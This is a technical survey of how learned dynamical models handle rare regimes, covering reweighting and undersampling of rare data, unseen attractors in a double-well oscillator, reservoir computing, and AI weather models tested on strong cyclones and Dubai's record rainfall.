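Researchers who can't collect new rare observations can give more weight to the error on each one they have, repeat the rare observations, or discard common ones until the regimes are balanced.

A simple calculation shows what each can achieve. Suppose someone has 9,900 common and 100 rare readings, all with noise variance σ², and wants an average in which both regimes count equally. Giving each rare reading a weight of 99 makes the variance of that average

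(σ²/4) × (1/9,900 + 1/100)

which is as precise as 396 readings split evenly between the regimes. Repeating each rare reading 99 times gives exactly the same result. Discarding 9,800 common readings leaves 200. With infinitely many common readings and a suitable weight, the figure would rise only to 400, while 10,000 readings collected evenly would count in full.

Weighting a rare observation and repeating it can affect training differently. Gradient descent usually uses small random batches, so an observation with a weight of 99 appears rarely but causes a step 99 times as large when it does. Repeating the observation spreads the same total effect over many ordinary steps. Yin and Li (2025), in *Learning Task-Specific Predictive Models for Scientific Computing*, cite reports that resampling often works better than reweighting. Discarding common observations reduces the computation needed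 for training, but can remove information the model needs. In the cubic example, the single reading at x = 2 was useful only because the common readings had already determined a.

Giving rare cases moderately more weight can work in practice. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes HRRRCast, a learned weather model for the contiguous United States. More than 90 percent of its training samples show little or no intense weather. For rainfall and radar reflectivity, the team raised the weight smoothly from 1 for ordinary values to 3 for extreme ones, over a range of roughly four to ten standard deviations. They capped it at 3 because weights that grow without limit can destabilize training or produce unrealistically strong storms. The weighting improved forecasts of intense events and left forecasts of common ones about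 as good as before.

Another attempt, *TailWeather* (2026), had the opposite effect. It trained a small add-on to correct the finished forecasts of FourCastNet, an existing weather model, with extra weight on extreme places and days. The correction cut the error in wind speed seven days ahead by 30 to 55 percent, but it made the forecasts worse at detecting extreme events at every lead time, for every hazard and in every test year. The experiment doesn't establish why, but one possible reason is that squared error favours the average of the possible outcomes, which rarely crosses the threshold for an extreme. Extra weight makes some cases count more, but squared error still pulls the forecast for each case towards an average.

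### The rare count as a limit

The calculation with 9,900 and 100 readings has a more general counterpart. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, study a learner that sorts inputs into two classes, one common and one rare in the training data but equally frequent in the test. They assume only that the frequency of inputs within each class changes gradually from one input to the next. In the worst case, no method can bring its error rate closer to the best possible one than

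1/(600 × n_min^(1/3))

where n_min is the number of rare examples. The number of common examples does not appear. Even a learner that knew everything about the common class would still have to work out where the rare class is more likely. A lookup table built after discarding the surplus common examples achieves the same rate, so in this setting nothing beats discarding by more than a constant factor. Halving the bound takes eight times as many rare examples.

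Their second setting is closer to regimes of a physical system. Here one rule governs both groups, but the groups occupy different ranges of inputs, with an overlap τ between 0 (no inputs in common) and 1 (identical). The bound becomes

1/(200 × [n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ]^(1/3))

where n_maj is the number of common examples. With 100 rare and 9,900 common examples, the quantity in square brackets is 200 at τ = 0 and 1,180 at τ = 0.1, so even a modest overlap makes the common data useful. Gentle and hard swings of the pendulum differ in energy, so no state belongs to both and the overlap is zero.

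Gentle swings may still help predict hard ones, because the bound covers only learners that assume nothing more than that nearby inputs behave alike. A model that contains the pendulum equation assumes far more, and Chatterji and colleagues say that a method needs some extra structure to beat discarding data.

They also tested neural networks on pictures of cats and dogs, starting with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test by about 6 percent, while adding only cats raised it little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it.

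Discarding data can improve a model even though it adds no information. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains why for classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary, placed as far as possible from both. The most extreme examples on each side determine where that boundary falls. Among 100 draws from a bell curve, the largest lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, and among 10,000 draws about 3.85. With classes of these sizes, the larger one therefore reaches further and pushes the boundary about 0.67 standard deviations towards the smaller one. Discarding the surplus examples removes this shift. If the data have hard limits and no tails, as in a uniform distribution, both classes reach about equally far and discarding makes no difference.

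This explanation doesn't carry over directly to a learned dynamical model, which predicts numbers and has no boundary to push. The older evidence for discarding also comes mostly from classification. In results that Chatterji and colleagues compiled, discarding 97 percent of a set of celebrity photographs gave 85.6 percent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 86.9 percent for the best method. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, discarding reached only 68.9 percent, compared with 78.0 percent for the best method.

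### Why weights can stop mattering

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reported that importance weights affected neural networks early in training, but that the effect faded. After enough training, the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones for most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256. Penalizing large parameters restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small follow-up, reached similar conclusions.

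Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove why this happens when a model predicts numbers and trains on squared error, as most learned dynamical models do. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training.) In a linear model with more parameters than observations, each step of gradient descent adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every observation exactly, so training reaches the same solution whatever the weights, which affect only the path it takes. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, and show that a penalty on the parameters helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

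The proof requires the model to fit its training data perfectly. HRRRCast probably never comes close, because it trains on nearly a decade of weather, much of it unpredictable in detail. Training therefore still trades accuracy on some examples against accuracy on others, and weighting the examples can change that balance.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but took until step 183 to tell the rare ones apart. With weights, it was improving evenly on all four by step 70. They also prove, in a simplified model, that the time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the data, and that weighting each class by one over the square root of its frequency evens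 out these times. Weighted and unweighted training eventually reach the same result, so the benefit of weights depends on stopping early.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, look at a common shortcut, in which researchers retrain only the last layer of a large network. That layer may have fewer parameters than there are observations, so weights continue to matter, but the obvious weight is too small. With d parameters, n observations and a rare share p, let δ = d/n. For two bell-shaped classes and squared error, the weight that equalizes their error rates is

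(1 − p)/p + [(1 − p)/p − 1] × δ/(2p − δ).

The first term is the usual ratio of common to rare observations. In a model with 100 parameters and 10,000 observations, of which 1 percent are rare, that ratio is 99, but the weight that equalizes the errors is 197. With 200 or more parameters, no weight can equalize them. Below that limit, weighting works better than discarding observations, especially when data are scarce.

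Weighting examples by group also helps less than choosing a better mix of groups for the training set. Rolf and colleagues found this when they compared training sets of the same size. Weighting helped most when a group's share was tiny, had little effect on two of their five datasets, and increased the error on the book reviews.

### Extreme pressures underground

Rashid, Li and colleagues (2026) directly changed the share of rare cases in *Physics-informed reservoir characterization from bulk and extreme pressure events*. Their networks estimate the permeability of underground rock (how easily fluid passes through it) from pressure readings at 200 points. The flow is steady, so the networks do not predict a next state, but the question about common and rare data is the same.

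The team simulated 50,000 random rock formations. They called a case extreme if the pressure at one critical location exceeded 1.285 megapascals, as it did in about 1 percent of the random cases. They generated thousands more extreme cases with a sampling method that targets them. They then trained networks on the 50,000 random cases, on those plus 5,000 extreme ones, or on the 5,000 extreme cases alone, and tested all the networks on 1,000 other extreme cases. Adding the 5,000 extreme cases to the random ones made the training set only a tenth larger, but raised the share of extreme cases from about 1 percent to about 10 percent.

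Networks trained only on random cases made much larger pressure errors on the extremes than on ordinary cases. Adding the 5,000 extremes to the training set substantially reduced those errors. Rashid and colleagues did not compare this with adding 5,000 ordinary cases, but the extra volume alone is an unlikely explanation, because training sets of 5,000 and 50,000 cases gave very similar results on ordinary cases.

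The gain also depended on the kind of network. One kind was trained only to match the permeability, while the other was also penalized for errors in the pressures that a flow simulator calculated from its estimate. Adding the extremes reduced the error range of the simulator-trained network by nearly twice as much as that of the other. When trained on the 5,000 extremes alone, the simulator-trained network was almost as accurate on extremes as its counterpart trained on 50,000 random cases was on ordinary ones. The network without the simulator still made much larger errors. Rashid and colleagues suggest that the extremes made that network's training data more varied and so harder to learn without the physics as a constraint.

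### Weighting by what the task needs

A task may depend on a few particular states, so balancing regimes is not always the right goal. In an example from Yin and Li, the true rate of change is −α|x|, the data cover −1 to 1 evenly, and the model has to be a straight line. Minimizing the average squared error gives a constant, −α/2, which is wrong almost everywhere. But if the task is to predict a trajectory that starts at x = 1 and decays towards zero, only positive x matters, and there the line −αx is exact.

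One method starts with ordinary training, then runs the task with the trained model to see which states it visits. It gives more weight to the training data near those states, especially where the model's errors are large, and trains again. Because the new model may visit different states, the method repeats these steps. It can't help for states with no training data nearby.

Yin and Li applied task-specific weights to a small version of a problem from chemistry. A molecule spends nearly all its time in one of a few stable shapes, and chemists want to find the easiest route between two of them, which passes over an energy barrier. The test used an artificial energy landscape with two low points. At the lowest temperature tested, a random sample is about 330 times less dense at the top of the barrier than at the deeper low point. A network trained on average squared error learns the forces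 well near the low point and poorly near the barrier, and more data from the same sampling does not change this. The task-specific weights usually gave a more accurate route, and the improvement was greatest when the training data had few points near the route.

In another test, they predicted up to 100 steps of the Lorenz system from a given starting point. The task-specific weights reduced the error in most cases. Two general-purpose schemes did not: one evened out the density of the data, and the other gave more weight to observations with large errors. In a third test, with a pendulum on a moving cart, the task-specific weights helped small networks more than large ones. This fits the proof by Zhai and colleagues, since a larger network can fit the data with less compromise.

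A model can also have a low average error and still be wrong about how often rare transitions happen. *Goal-oriented learning of stochastic differential equations using error bounds on path-space observables* (2026) points out that the standard training objectives for randomly driven systems don't guarantee an accurate estimate of the average time a system takes to cross from one state to another. It proposes training on an objective that bounds the error in a chosen quantity, such as this crossing time.

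## What a model can know about regimes it has never seen

Reweighting, repeating or discarding observations can rebalance a training set, but it can't help with a regime the set doesn't include. A model's predictions for that regime depend entirely on how it extrapolates from the regimes it was trained on. Systems with several attractors are a hard test of this extrapolation, because a trajectory that has settled at one attractor never visits the others.

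### A ball in a double well

The Duffing oscillator describes a ball rolling along a track with two hollows and a hump between them. Its position x and velocity y follow

dx/dt = y

dy/dt = ay − bx − cx³

where a = −1/2, b = −1 and c = 1/10. The term ay is friction, and the other two are the pull of the slope. That pull is zero at x = 0, the top of the hump, and at x = ±√10, or about ±3.16, the bottoms of the hollows. The slightest touch sends the ball off the hump, so only the two hollows are attractors. A system with more than one attractor is *multistable*.

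The ball's energy is

E = y²/2 − x²/2 + x⁴/40

and friction can only lower it. A ball at rest on the hump has E = 0, and one at rest in either hollow has E = −2.5. Once E is negative, the ball can never cross the hump again. From then on, its motion would be the same if the other hollow were deeper, shallower or missing.

A basin extends beyond its hollow, however. The ball has E = −1.6 when released from rest at x = 4, and it stays on the right. When released from rest at x = 6, it has enough energy to roll through the right hollow, cross the hump and settle on the left. The left basin therefore includes many states on the right.

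Göring and colleagues surveyed the systems that 59 papers used to test learned dynamical models. Chaotic systems with three variables appeared 29 times, but explicitly multistable systems only three times.

### Measuring what a model has missed

Göring and colleagues argue that mean squared error is a poor test here. In a chaotic system, even a perfect model soon drifts from the true trajectory if its starting state is slightly off, and squared error may not reveal a missing attractor. They define two other error measures, both evaluated from starting points throughout a region of the state space.

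The *statistical error* compares how often the system and the model visit different states. Both run for the same length of time from each starting point, and each run gives a distribution of visited states. The error is how far one distribution would have to move to match the other, averaged over many directions in the state space and over the starting points.

The *topological error* is the share of starting points from which the model settles into the wrong long-run behaviour. The behaviour counts as correct if the model ends close to the true final states and its Lyapunov exponents have the right signs, with the largest accurate to within 25 percent. These exponents are the rates at which nearby trajectories separate or converge.

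Suppose a model sends every ball to the left hollow. In a test region that is symmetric about the hump, half the starting points belong to the right basin, so the topological error is 0.5. From each of those points, the model's ball ends 6.32 units from the true one. Averaged over all directions, that distance is about 4.0. Only half the starting points are affected, so the statistical error approaches 2.0 in a long run.

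Göring and colleagues prove that when a model misses an attractor, both errors are proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin. From any starting point in the basin, the model ends up near a different attractor from the true system, so the distributions of states they visit must differ. Adding up these differences over the basin gives the average difference times the basin's volume. For the topological error, every starting point in the basin counts as wrong, provided the attractors are far enough apart for the test to distinguish them.

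Measuring topological error by volume gives all starting states equal weight. If a power grid blacks out from only 1 percent of its possible states, a model that misses the blackout has a topological error of 0.01. Like the overall error for the hallway pendulum, this low error can hide the most important failure.

### Why a perfect fit leaves the other basin open

A second theorem concerns models flexible enough to represent any smooth rule. Göring and colleagues prove that infinitely many of these rules fit the seen basin perfectly but are wrong in the unseen one.

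The proof constructs them. Let f be the true rule, and choose a small patch of states inside the unseen basin, away from its attractor. Let Λ be a smooth function that equals 1 in the middle of the patch and falls to 0 at its edge, and let s be a rule that pulls nearby states towards one point in the patch. The new rule is

g(x) = f(x) + Λ(x)[s(x) − f(x)]

Outside the patch, g equals f, so it reproduces every trajectory in the seen basin exactly. In the middle of the patch, g equals s and creates an attractor that the real system lacks. That attractor could be at any of infinitely many points, and no amount of data from the seen basin would rule any of them out.

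A dab of glue on the track at x = 1.5, between the hump and the right hollow, would be a physical version of such a patch. Suppose the glue catches only balls moving slower than about 1.8. Any ball that ends up in the left hollow passes x = 1.5 at least that fast, so no trajectory in the left basin will ever reveal the glue.

The theorem shows that wrong models exist, but not that training will produce one. Göring and colleagues call a problem *strictly learnable* only if every model that is perfect on the seen basin is also perfect on the unseen one. A problem can fail to meet this definition even if a particular training method usually finds the right answer.

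### When one trajectory is enough

The outcome changes if the modeller supplies the right terms. In sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), the modeller writes down a list of candidate terms ψ, and the method fits

dy/dt = θ₁ψ₁(x, y) + θ₂ψ₂(x, y) + …

while setting as many of the coefficients θ as possible to zero. Göring and colleagues prove that one trajectory from one basin is enough to determine the whole system, provided the list contains the true terms and no fixed combination of the listed terms is zero all along the trajectory.

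The proof relies on least squares. If no such combination exists, only one set of coefficients fits the trajectory, for the same reason that a full-rank data matrix determines a linear system. The coefficients are the same at every state, so finding them in one basin gives the rule in all the others. For the ball, the resting points satisfy x² = −b/c, so values of b and c that put one at −3.16 also put the other at +3.16.

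The condition on the trajectory can fail. If a trajectory runs around the circle x² + y² = 1 and the list includes 1, x² and y², adding a multiple of x² + y² − 1 to the rule doesn't change the fit. Göring and colleagues show this on a system with two closed loops. SINDy recovered the whole system from a trajectory that approached one loop, but not from the other loop, which satisfies an equation of this kind. Using another trajectory or shortening the list fixes the problem.

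Leaving out a true term is worse. Suppose the list for the ball stops at x², and the data come from small swings in the left hollow. The best fit is then close to

pull = −2u + 0.95u²

where u is the distance to the right of the hollow's bottom. This describes small swings well, but it puts the top of the hump at x = −1.05 instead of 0. Beyond that point the pull to the right keeps growing, so the model has no right hollow, and a ball that crosses the hump accelerates forever.

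Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025), in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, study assumptions that fall between restricting the rule to a fixed list of terms and allowing any smooth rule. If the rule is assumed only to be continuous, a single trajectory must come arbitrarily close to every state to determine it. If the rule is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, a trajectory that covers much less is enough. The patched rule g is not analytic, because Λ is zero throughout a region but not everywhere.

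One of their examples is a trajectory that spirals into a resting point. Every straight line through that point crosses the spiral infinitely often, at places that crowd together near the centre. If two analytic rules agree on the spiral, their difference is zero at all those places, which forces it to be zero along the entire line. This holds for every such line, so the rules agree everywhere. The researchers also prove that one trajectory on the Lorenz attractor determines the equations among all analytic rules, because it wanders so widely. If a system conserves a quantity such as energy, no single trajectory determines its equations among all analytic rules, but knowing the conservation law in advance can make the answer unique.

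The ball also spirals into its hollow, so the same argument implies that a perfect recording on the left would determine the shape of the track on the right. But the proof relies on ever smaller loops of the spiral, and in practice any noise soon hides them, because small swings shrink to 0.7 percent of their size in 20 time units.

### What networks learned from one basin

Göring and colleagues trained recurrent networks, neural ODEs (networks that learn the rate of change) and reservoir computers on four Duffing trajectories from a single basin, repeating the training 50 times for each kind of model. These general-purpose models followed the training trajectories closely but failed to reproduce the other basin. When trained on both basins, the same kinds of model reproduced both, so they had enough capacity. The results were similar for a system with two chaotic attractors.

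The recurrent network's error over the whole test region stayed high no matter how much data from one basin it was trained on, but fell quickly when the data came from both basins.

They also took 20 recurrent networks that had learned both basins and retrained each of them 20 times on data from only one. The error in the other basin rose about 20-fold, while the error in the basin used for retraining hardly changed. The networks had effectively unlearned the second attractor, even though they could have kept it without losing accuracy on the retraining data.

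The network has 504 parameters. With data from both basins, the training error was flat in about 182 directions of the parameter space, so moving a short way along them barely changed it. Without the second basin's data, about 311 directions were flat. Training can drift along such directions and lose the second attractor with almost no increase in the error.

Two other tendencies probably made this worse. Recurrent networks that started with the usual small random weights had only one resting point before training. Networks that had learned both basins also sat in narrower minima of the training error, whereas gradient descent tends to favour wide ones.

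### A model that found the other hollow

In *Learning Beyond Experience*, Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) obtained the opposite result using only reservoir computers, with the same Duffing equation and values of a, b and c.

A reservoir computer passes its input through a network of randomly connected nodes, the *reservoir*. In their Duffing experiments, the nodes' activity r followed

r(t+1) = tanh(Wr(t) + Vu(t) + d)

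where u is the observed input, and W, V and d are random numbers that never change. The function tanh keeps each node's activity between −1 and 1. The forecast is a weighted sum of the activities, and training adjusts only the weights in that sum. It does so in one step, by least squares with a small penalty on large weights. To make a forecast, the user first feeds in a short stretch of real observations, the *warm-up*, so that the nodes' activity reflects the system's recent past. The reservoir's forecasts then take the place of the observations.

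Norton and colleagues trained a reservoir of 75 nodes on ten trajectories that started with positions and velocities between −10 and 10 and all ended in the left-hand hollow. After a warm-up of ten observations, the model correctly predicted a resting point in the right-hand hollow, and only one of 36 sample forecasts ended in the wrong hollow. In a larger test, where the reservoir observed only the ball's position, most of its errors were near the boundary between the basins, where a tiny difference in the ball's motion can change which hollow it ends in.

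The model's accuracy depended heavily on the range of starting points used in training. With starts between −6 and 6, the model still found the right hollow but made more mistakes far from the centre. With starts between −4 and 4, it missed the right hollow and predicted a resting point near x = 1.11 that does not exist. Adding more trajectories from a narrow range did not fix this, but a few from a wide range were often enough. Once the range reached about 7, training on one basin worked about as well as training on both.

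They also tested a harder system, an iron pendulum swinging above three magnets. It has three attractors, one at each magnet, and their basins are so finely interwoven that a small error easily changes the outcome. A reservoir of 2,500 nodes, trained on 100 trajectories that all ended at the same magnet, predicted the correct magnet 67 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for guessing the magnet nearest to the pendulum at the end of the warm-up. At one unseen magnet, the model wrongly predicted that the pendulum would settle into a small endless loop instead of coming to rest.

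### Why the two experiments disagree

The two Duffing experiments differed in several ways at once:

| Reservoir experiment | Göring and colleagues | Norton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training trajectories | 4 | 10 |
| Steps in each | 4,000 | 500 |
| Time units in each | 40 | 5 |
| Total observations | 16,000 | 5,000 |
| Nodes | 500 | 75 |
| Warm-up observations | 1 | 10 |
| Penalty on large weights | none | small |

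Norton and colleagues succeeded with less than a third as many observations. In the longer trajectories, a ball that has settled into small swings is almost motionless for the second half of the record, so about 8,000 of the 16,000 observations probably add little. The short trajectories end before this happens, and they come from more starting points. The result favours diversity over volume, but the comparison wasn't controlled.

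Trajectories from wide starting ranges also cover more of the right-hand side of the track. A ball that rolls from x = 6 into the left hollow passes the bottom of the right one at high speed. The slope's pull depends only on position, so even a fast pass reveals the track's shape there. This can't be the full explanation, because training on the left basin within ±4 failed, even though about a quarter of that region also lies to the right of the hump. Norton and colleagues conclude that the training data must include enough motion far from the attractors.

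The warm-up may also have mattered. Göring and colleagues gave their reservoir only one warm-up observation, to keep the comparison with the other models fair. The reservoir started from zero activity and carried over 70 percent of its previous activity at each step, so one observation could not fully synchronize it with the system. The reservoir in the other experiment had a much shorter memory and received ten warm-up observations.

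Warm-up was a problem in an earlier study of the magnetic pendulum. Zhang and Cornelius (2022), in *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*, trained each reservoir on one trajectory and tested whether it could reproduce that trajectory. The reservoirs succeeded only after a warm-up almost as long as the pendulum's wandering phase. By then the pendulum was nearly trapped at a magnet, so there was little left to predict. In the later paper, reservoirs trained on 100 trajectories needed only two time units of warm-up.

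Finally, the training method makes a model more likely to learn some rules than others. Norton and colleagues agree that the rule in one part of the state space does not determine the rule elsewhere, so their success must depend on some built-in bias. They suggest that the penalty on large weights biases training toward simple rules, which for these systems happened to continue correctly into the unseen basins. The theorem about infinitely many wrong models still holds, but training did not produce one of them. Neither paper tests the penalty, the warm-up and trajectory length separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

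### What equations can replace, and what they can't

Zhang and Cornelius also tested how much knowing the equations helps. They used *next-generation reservoir computing*, which replaces the random nodes with terms chosen by the modeller and calculated from the last few states. (*How more data can hurt* (2024) reports that adding data can make this method unstable.) With the exact formulas for the magnets' pull, a model trained on a single trajectory predicted the right magnet for 85 percent of starting points across all three basins. With 1,000 general-purpose terms, a model trained on 100 trajectories was right for only 53 percent, even though it fitted its training data almost perfectly.

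The formulas had to be very accurate. When Zhang and Cornelius moved the assumed positions of the magnets by about 1 percent, accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to below 50 percent, even with 100 training trajectories. Random guessing would give 33 percent. More data could not correct the error, because the method adjusts how strongly each magnet pulls but not where it is. Treating the positions as unknowns might have corrected them, as it did for the rod length in the earlier pendulum model. The finely interwoven basins also magnify small errors. When Zhang and Cornelius raised the pendulum, the basins became simpler and the general-purpose terms worked much better.

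Some models that seem to predict regimes they have never seen may succeed because they were given the right mathematical terms. *Learning unseen coexisting attractors* (2022) reports that next-generation reservoirs trained on one attractor of a four-variable system reproduced the others accurately. Zhang and Cornelius point out that the system's equations contain no terms more complicated than products of two variables. A standard list of such terms therefore includes all those in the true equations, and training only has to find the coefficients.

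Modellers can also build in a single fact about a system without knowing its equations. Zaman, Khan and de Jong (2026), in *Reconstructing hidden attractors with reservoir computing*, studied a chaotic system that has no resting points. Their reservoirs often reproduced its attractor well but added a false resting point elsewhere. In the one case they examined, training on additional trajectories that had not yet reached the attractor moved the false point without removing it. They then changed one equation in the reservoir so that the reservoir could have no resting points, whatever it learned. After the change, 47 of 420 settings passed their tests, up from 14. The change rules out only resting points, so the rest of the basin structure could still be wrong.

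Built-in structure can replace observations when the same unknown numbers govern both regimes, as b and c govern both hollows. A preference for simple rules can sometimes do the same, but only if the unseen regime continues the pattern of the seen one. A weather model trained without strong cyclones relies on a similar assumption when it forecasts one. Neither built-in structure nor a preference for simple rules can reveal something that acts only in the unseen regime, such as the glue at x = 1.5. Someone has to know about the glue already or observe the ball there.

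Göring and colleagues recommend testing a model's new predictions by experiment. For the ball, a good first test would be to release it from rest at x = 1. The model without glue predicts that the ball will roll into the right hollow, so the model is wrong if the ball stops at 1.5 instead. If the ball reaches the hollow, the test confirms that the hollow exists and checks the states along one path, but there could still be a patch of glue elsewhere in the basin.

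## The experiment that removed strong cyclones, and the dispute over record-breaking weather

The ball on the track has two state variables, whereas a global weather model has about 20 million. Nobody can work out on paper whether such a model will extend what it learned from weak storms to strong ones, but researchers can test this by leaving strong storms out of the training data.

AI weather models usually learn from a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather. The most common one is ERA5, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by running a physics-based model through past decades and repeatedly nudging it towards the observations. This gives a complete map of the atmosphere for each moment, on a grid of about a million points. FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, takes 20 variables at every point and predicts their values six hours later, so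 a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. Training makes its predictions match ERA5 as closely as possible on average, without giving the network any equations of motion.

### Two training sets of the same size

Meteorologists rank tropical cyclones (hurricanes in the Atlantic, typhoons in the western Pacific) from Category 1 to Category 5. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) used this pressure to decide which parts of ERA5 to exclude from FourCastNet's training data.

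The full training set contained about 54,000 snapshots of the globe from 1979 to 2015. The researchers took one copy and deleted every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa); normal pressure is about 1,013. They also deleted the two snapshots before each of these, because part of the training uses snapshots two steps ahead. This removed roughly the storms of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of all snapshots.

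A model trained on the remaining data might do worse simply because it had less data. Sun and colleagues therefore made a second training set of the same size and seasonal mix by deleting other snapshots at random and keeping all the strong storms. They also made two sets that each left out strong storms from just one region, the western Pacific in one and the North Atlantic in the other.

Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each of the five sets, 25 in all, and each network took about a week on four graphics processors. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose central pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, a threshold that corresponds roughly to Category 5. They list thirteen of the storms in the western Pacific, four in the North Atlantic and three in the Indian Ocean. One of the 20 never occurred and appears in ERA5 only because of an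 error in the underlying physics-based model. Every network started from 51 slightly different initial states for each storm, so the five networks trained on each set produced 255 forecasts per storm.

### Forecasts that weakened as the storm grew

Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 kilometres an hour within a day in September 2023. The networks trained on strong storms forecast this intensification about a day late, but the pressure in almost all their forecasts eventually fell below 970 hPa. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on these networks would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign that anything was wrong.

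The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecast began a day before a storm passed 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong storms predicted that it would intensify for about a day, and then the intensification slowed sharply near that threshold. When the forecast began a day after, they predicted that the storm would weaken towards the pressures in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

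| Training set | Share of snapshots kept | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | Intensified, though somewhat too little |
| Other snapshots removed at random | 75% | About the same |
| Strong storms removed everywhere | 75% | Stalled near 980 hPa, or weakened from the start |
| Strong western Pacific storms removed | about 87% | In that ocean, intensified, many to below 970 hPa |
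| Strong North Atlantic storms removed | about 98% | In that ocean, intensified, many to below 970 hPa |

Removing a quarter of the data made no visible difference as long as the strong storms remained. The usual scores did not reveal the failure, because all versions did about equally well on global weather, tropical weather, and Category 1 and 2 storms. They even predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms equally well, because large-scale winds steer a cyclone and those winds are not rare. As with the hallway pendulum, a low overall error hid a large error in one regime.

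### Why another ocean helped and midlatitude storms did not

The training set without strong cyclones still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, since storms outside the tropics often reach such low pressures. If covering the range of each variable were enough, these storms should have helped the model forecast strong cyclones.

But the two kinds of storm work differently. A tropical cyclone is driven by heat from condensing water vapour, and its winds are strongest near the centre, whereas a midlatitude storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. In ERA5, tropical winds get markedly stronger as the pressure drops below 1,000 hPa, while in midlatitudes very low pressure often comes with light winds. The network receives all the variables together, so a deep midlatitude low and a deep tropical cyclone are very different inputs even when their pressures match.

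As with the pendulum's angle and speed, a training set can cover each variable without covering their combinations. Suppose we divide pressure and wind into ten ranges each. Ten observations can cover every range of both variables, but they leave at least 90 of the 100 combinations empty. Physics rules out many of those, but it allows the combination of low pressure and strong wind found in a strong tropical cyclone.

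Atlantic and Pacific cyclones have similar combinations of wind and pressure, and what the networks learned in one ocean carried over to the other. Networks trained without strong western Pacific storms did about as well as the full-data version on three of the thirteen test storms from that region. They did worse on the others, possibly because they had trained on fewer strong storms overall. Sun and colleagues found the transfer somewhat surprising because the inputs indirectly reveal a storm's location, so a network could have learned each ocean separately. The Atlantic result is based on only four test storms.

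The networks managed this without reproducing the balance of forces in a cyclone. Above the lowest layer of air, the wind V at a distance r from the centre approximately satisfies

g dZ/dr = V²/r + fV

where g is gravity, Z is the height at which the air reaches a given pressure, and f accounts for the Earth's rotation. For a wind of 50 metres a second, 50 kilometres from the centre and at 20 degrees latitude, Z has to rise by about 5 metres for every kilometre outwards. The storms in ERA5 obey this balance. Forecasts from the full-data networks broke it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and so did forecasts from the networks without strong storms. Since the full-data networks still predicted intensity much better, Sun and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the missing examples. They doubt that enforcing the balance would fix it.

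### Thousands of examples, not a handful

The two main training sets were the same size, so the experiment separates diversity from volume unusually well. It does not show that a handful of strong storms would have been enough. The difference came from about 13,500 snapshots, many of them successive views of the same storm, and nobody tried putting back only ten or a hundred storms.

A strong cyclone is present somewhere in the tropics in about a quarter of the snapshots, but it covers only a small part of the map. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, cite an estimate that cyclones of all strengths occupy about 0.5 percent of the grid points in climate simulations. Because the training error is averaged over the whole grid, strong cyclones carry far less than a quarter of the weight.

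The training data went no lower than 988 hPa and the test storms were all below 970, so the experiment is weak evidence about storms just beyond the training range. It also covered only one model and one kind of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to share the limitation because those models learn in much the same way, but they leave open whether other extremes, such as strong heatwaves, are easier than cyclones to learn from weaker examples.

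### Dubai's record rain

If a model can use storms from another ocean, weather that breaks a record in one place may still resemble its training data. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that 144 millimetres of rain fell at Dubai Airport in 24 hours on 16 April 2024, about as much as in a normal year and a half. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 millimetres for that area in the years used for training.

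Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared three AI models' forecasts of this storm in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both predicted more than 50 millimetres, while FuXi predicted only about 25. FuXi's forecast one day ahead reached 44.

A model could predict such a storm by *extrapolating* from weaker storms near Dubai, or by learning from equally strong storms of the same kind elsewhere, which Sun and colleagues call *translocation*. Translocation was possible because many midlatitude storms in the Northern Hemisphere had brought as much rain or more.

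Dubai is also an example of a new combination of familiar values. Neither the southerly wind nor the humidity was a record for the area, but the amount of moisture the wind carried was. Suppose the strongest southerly wind on record blew at 20 metres a second and held 4 grams of water per kilogram of air, while the moistest air held 14 grams but moved at 5 metres a second. Multiplying wind speed by moisture gives 80 and 70. A wind of 18 metres a second with 12 grams breaks neither record, but the product is 216.

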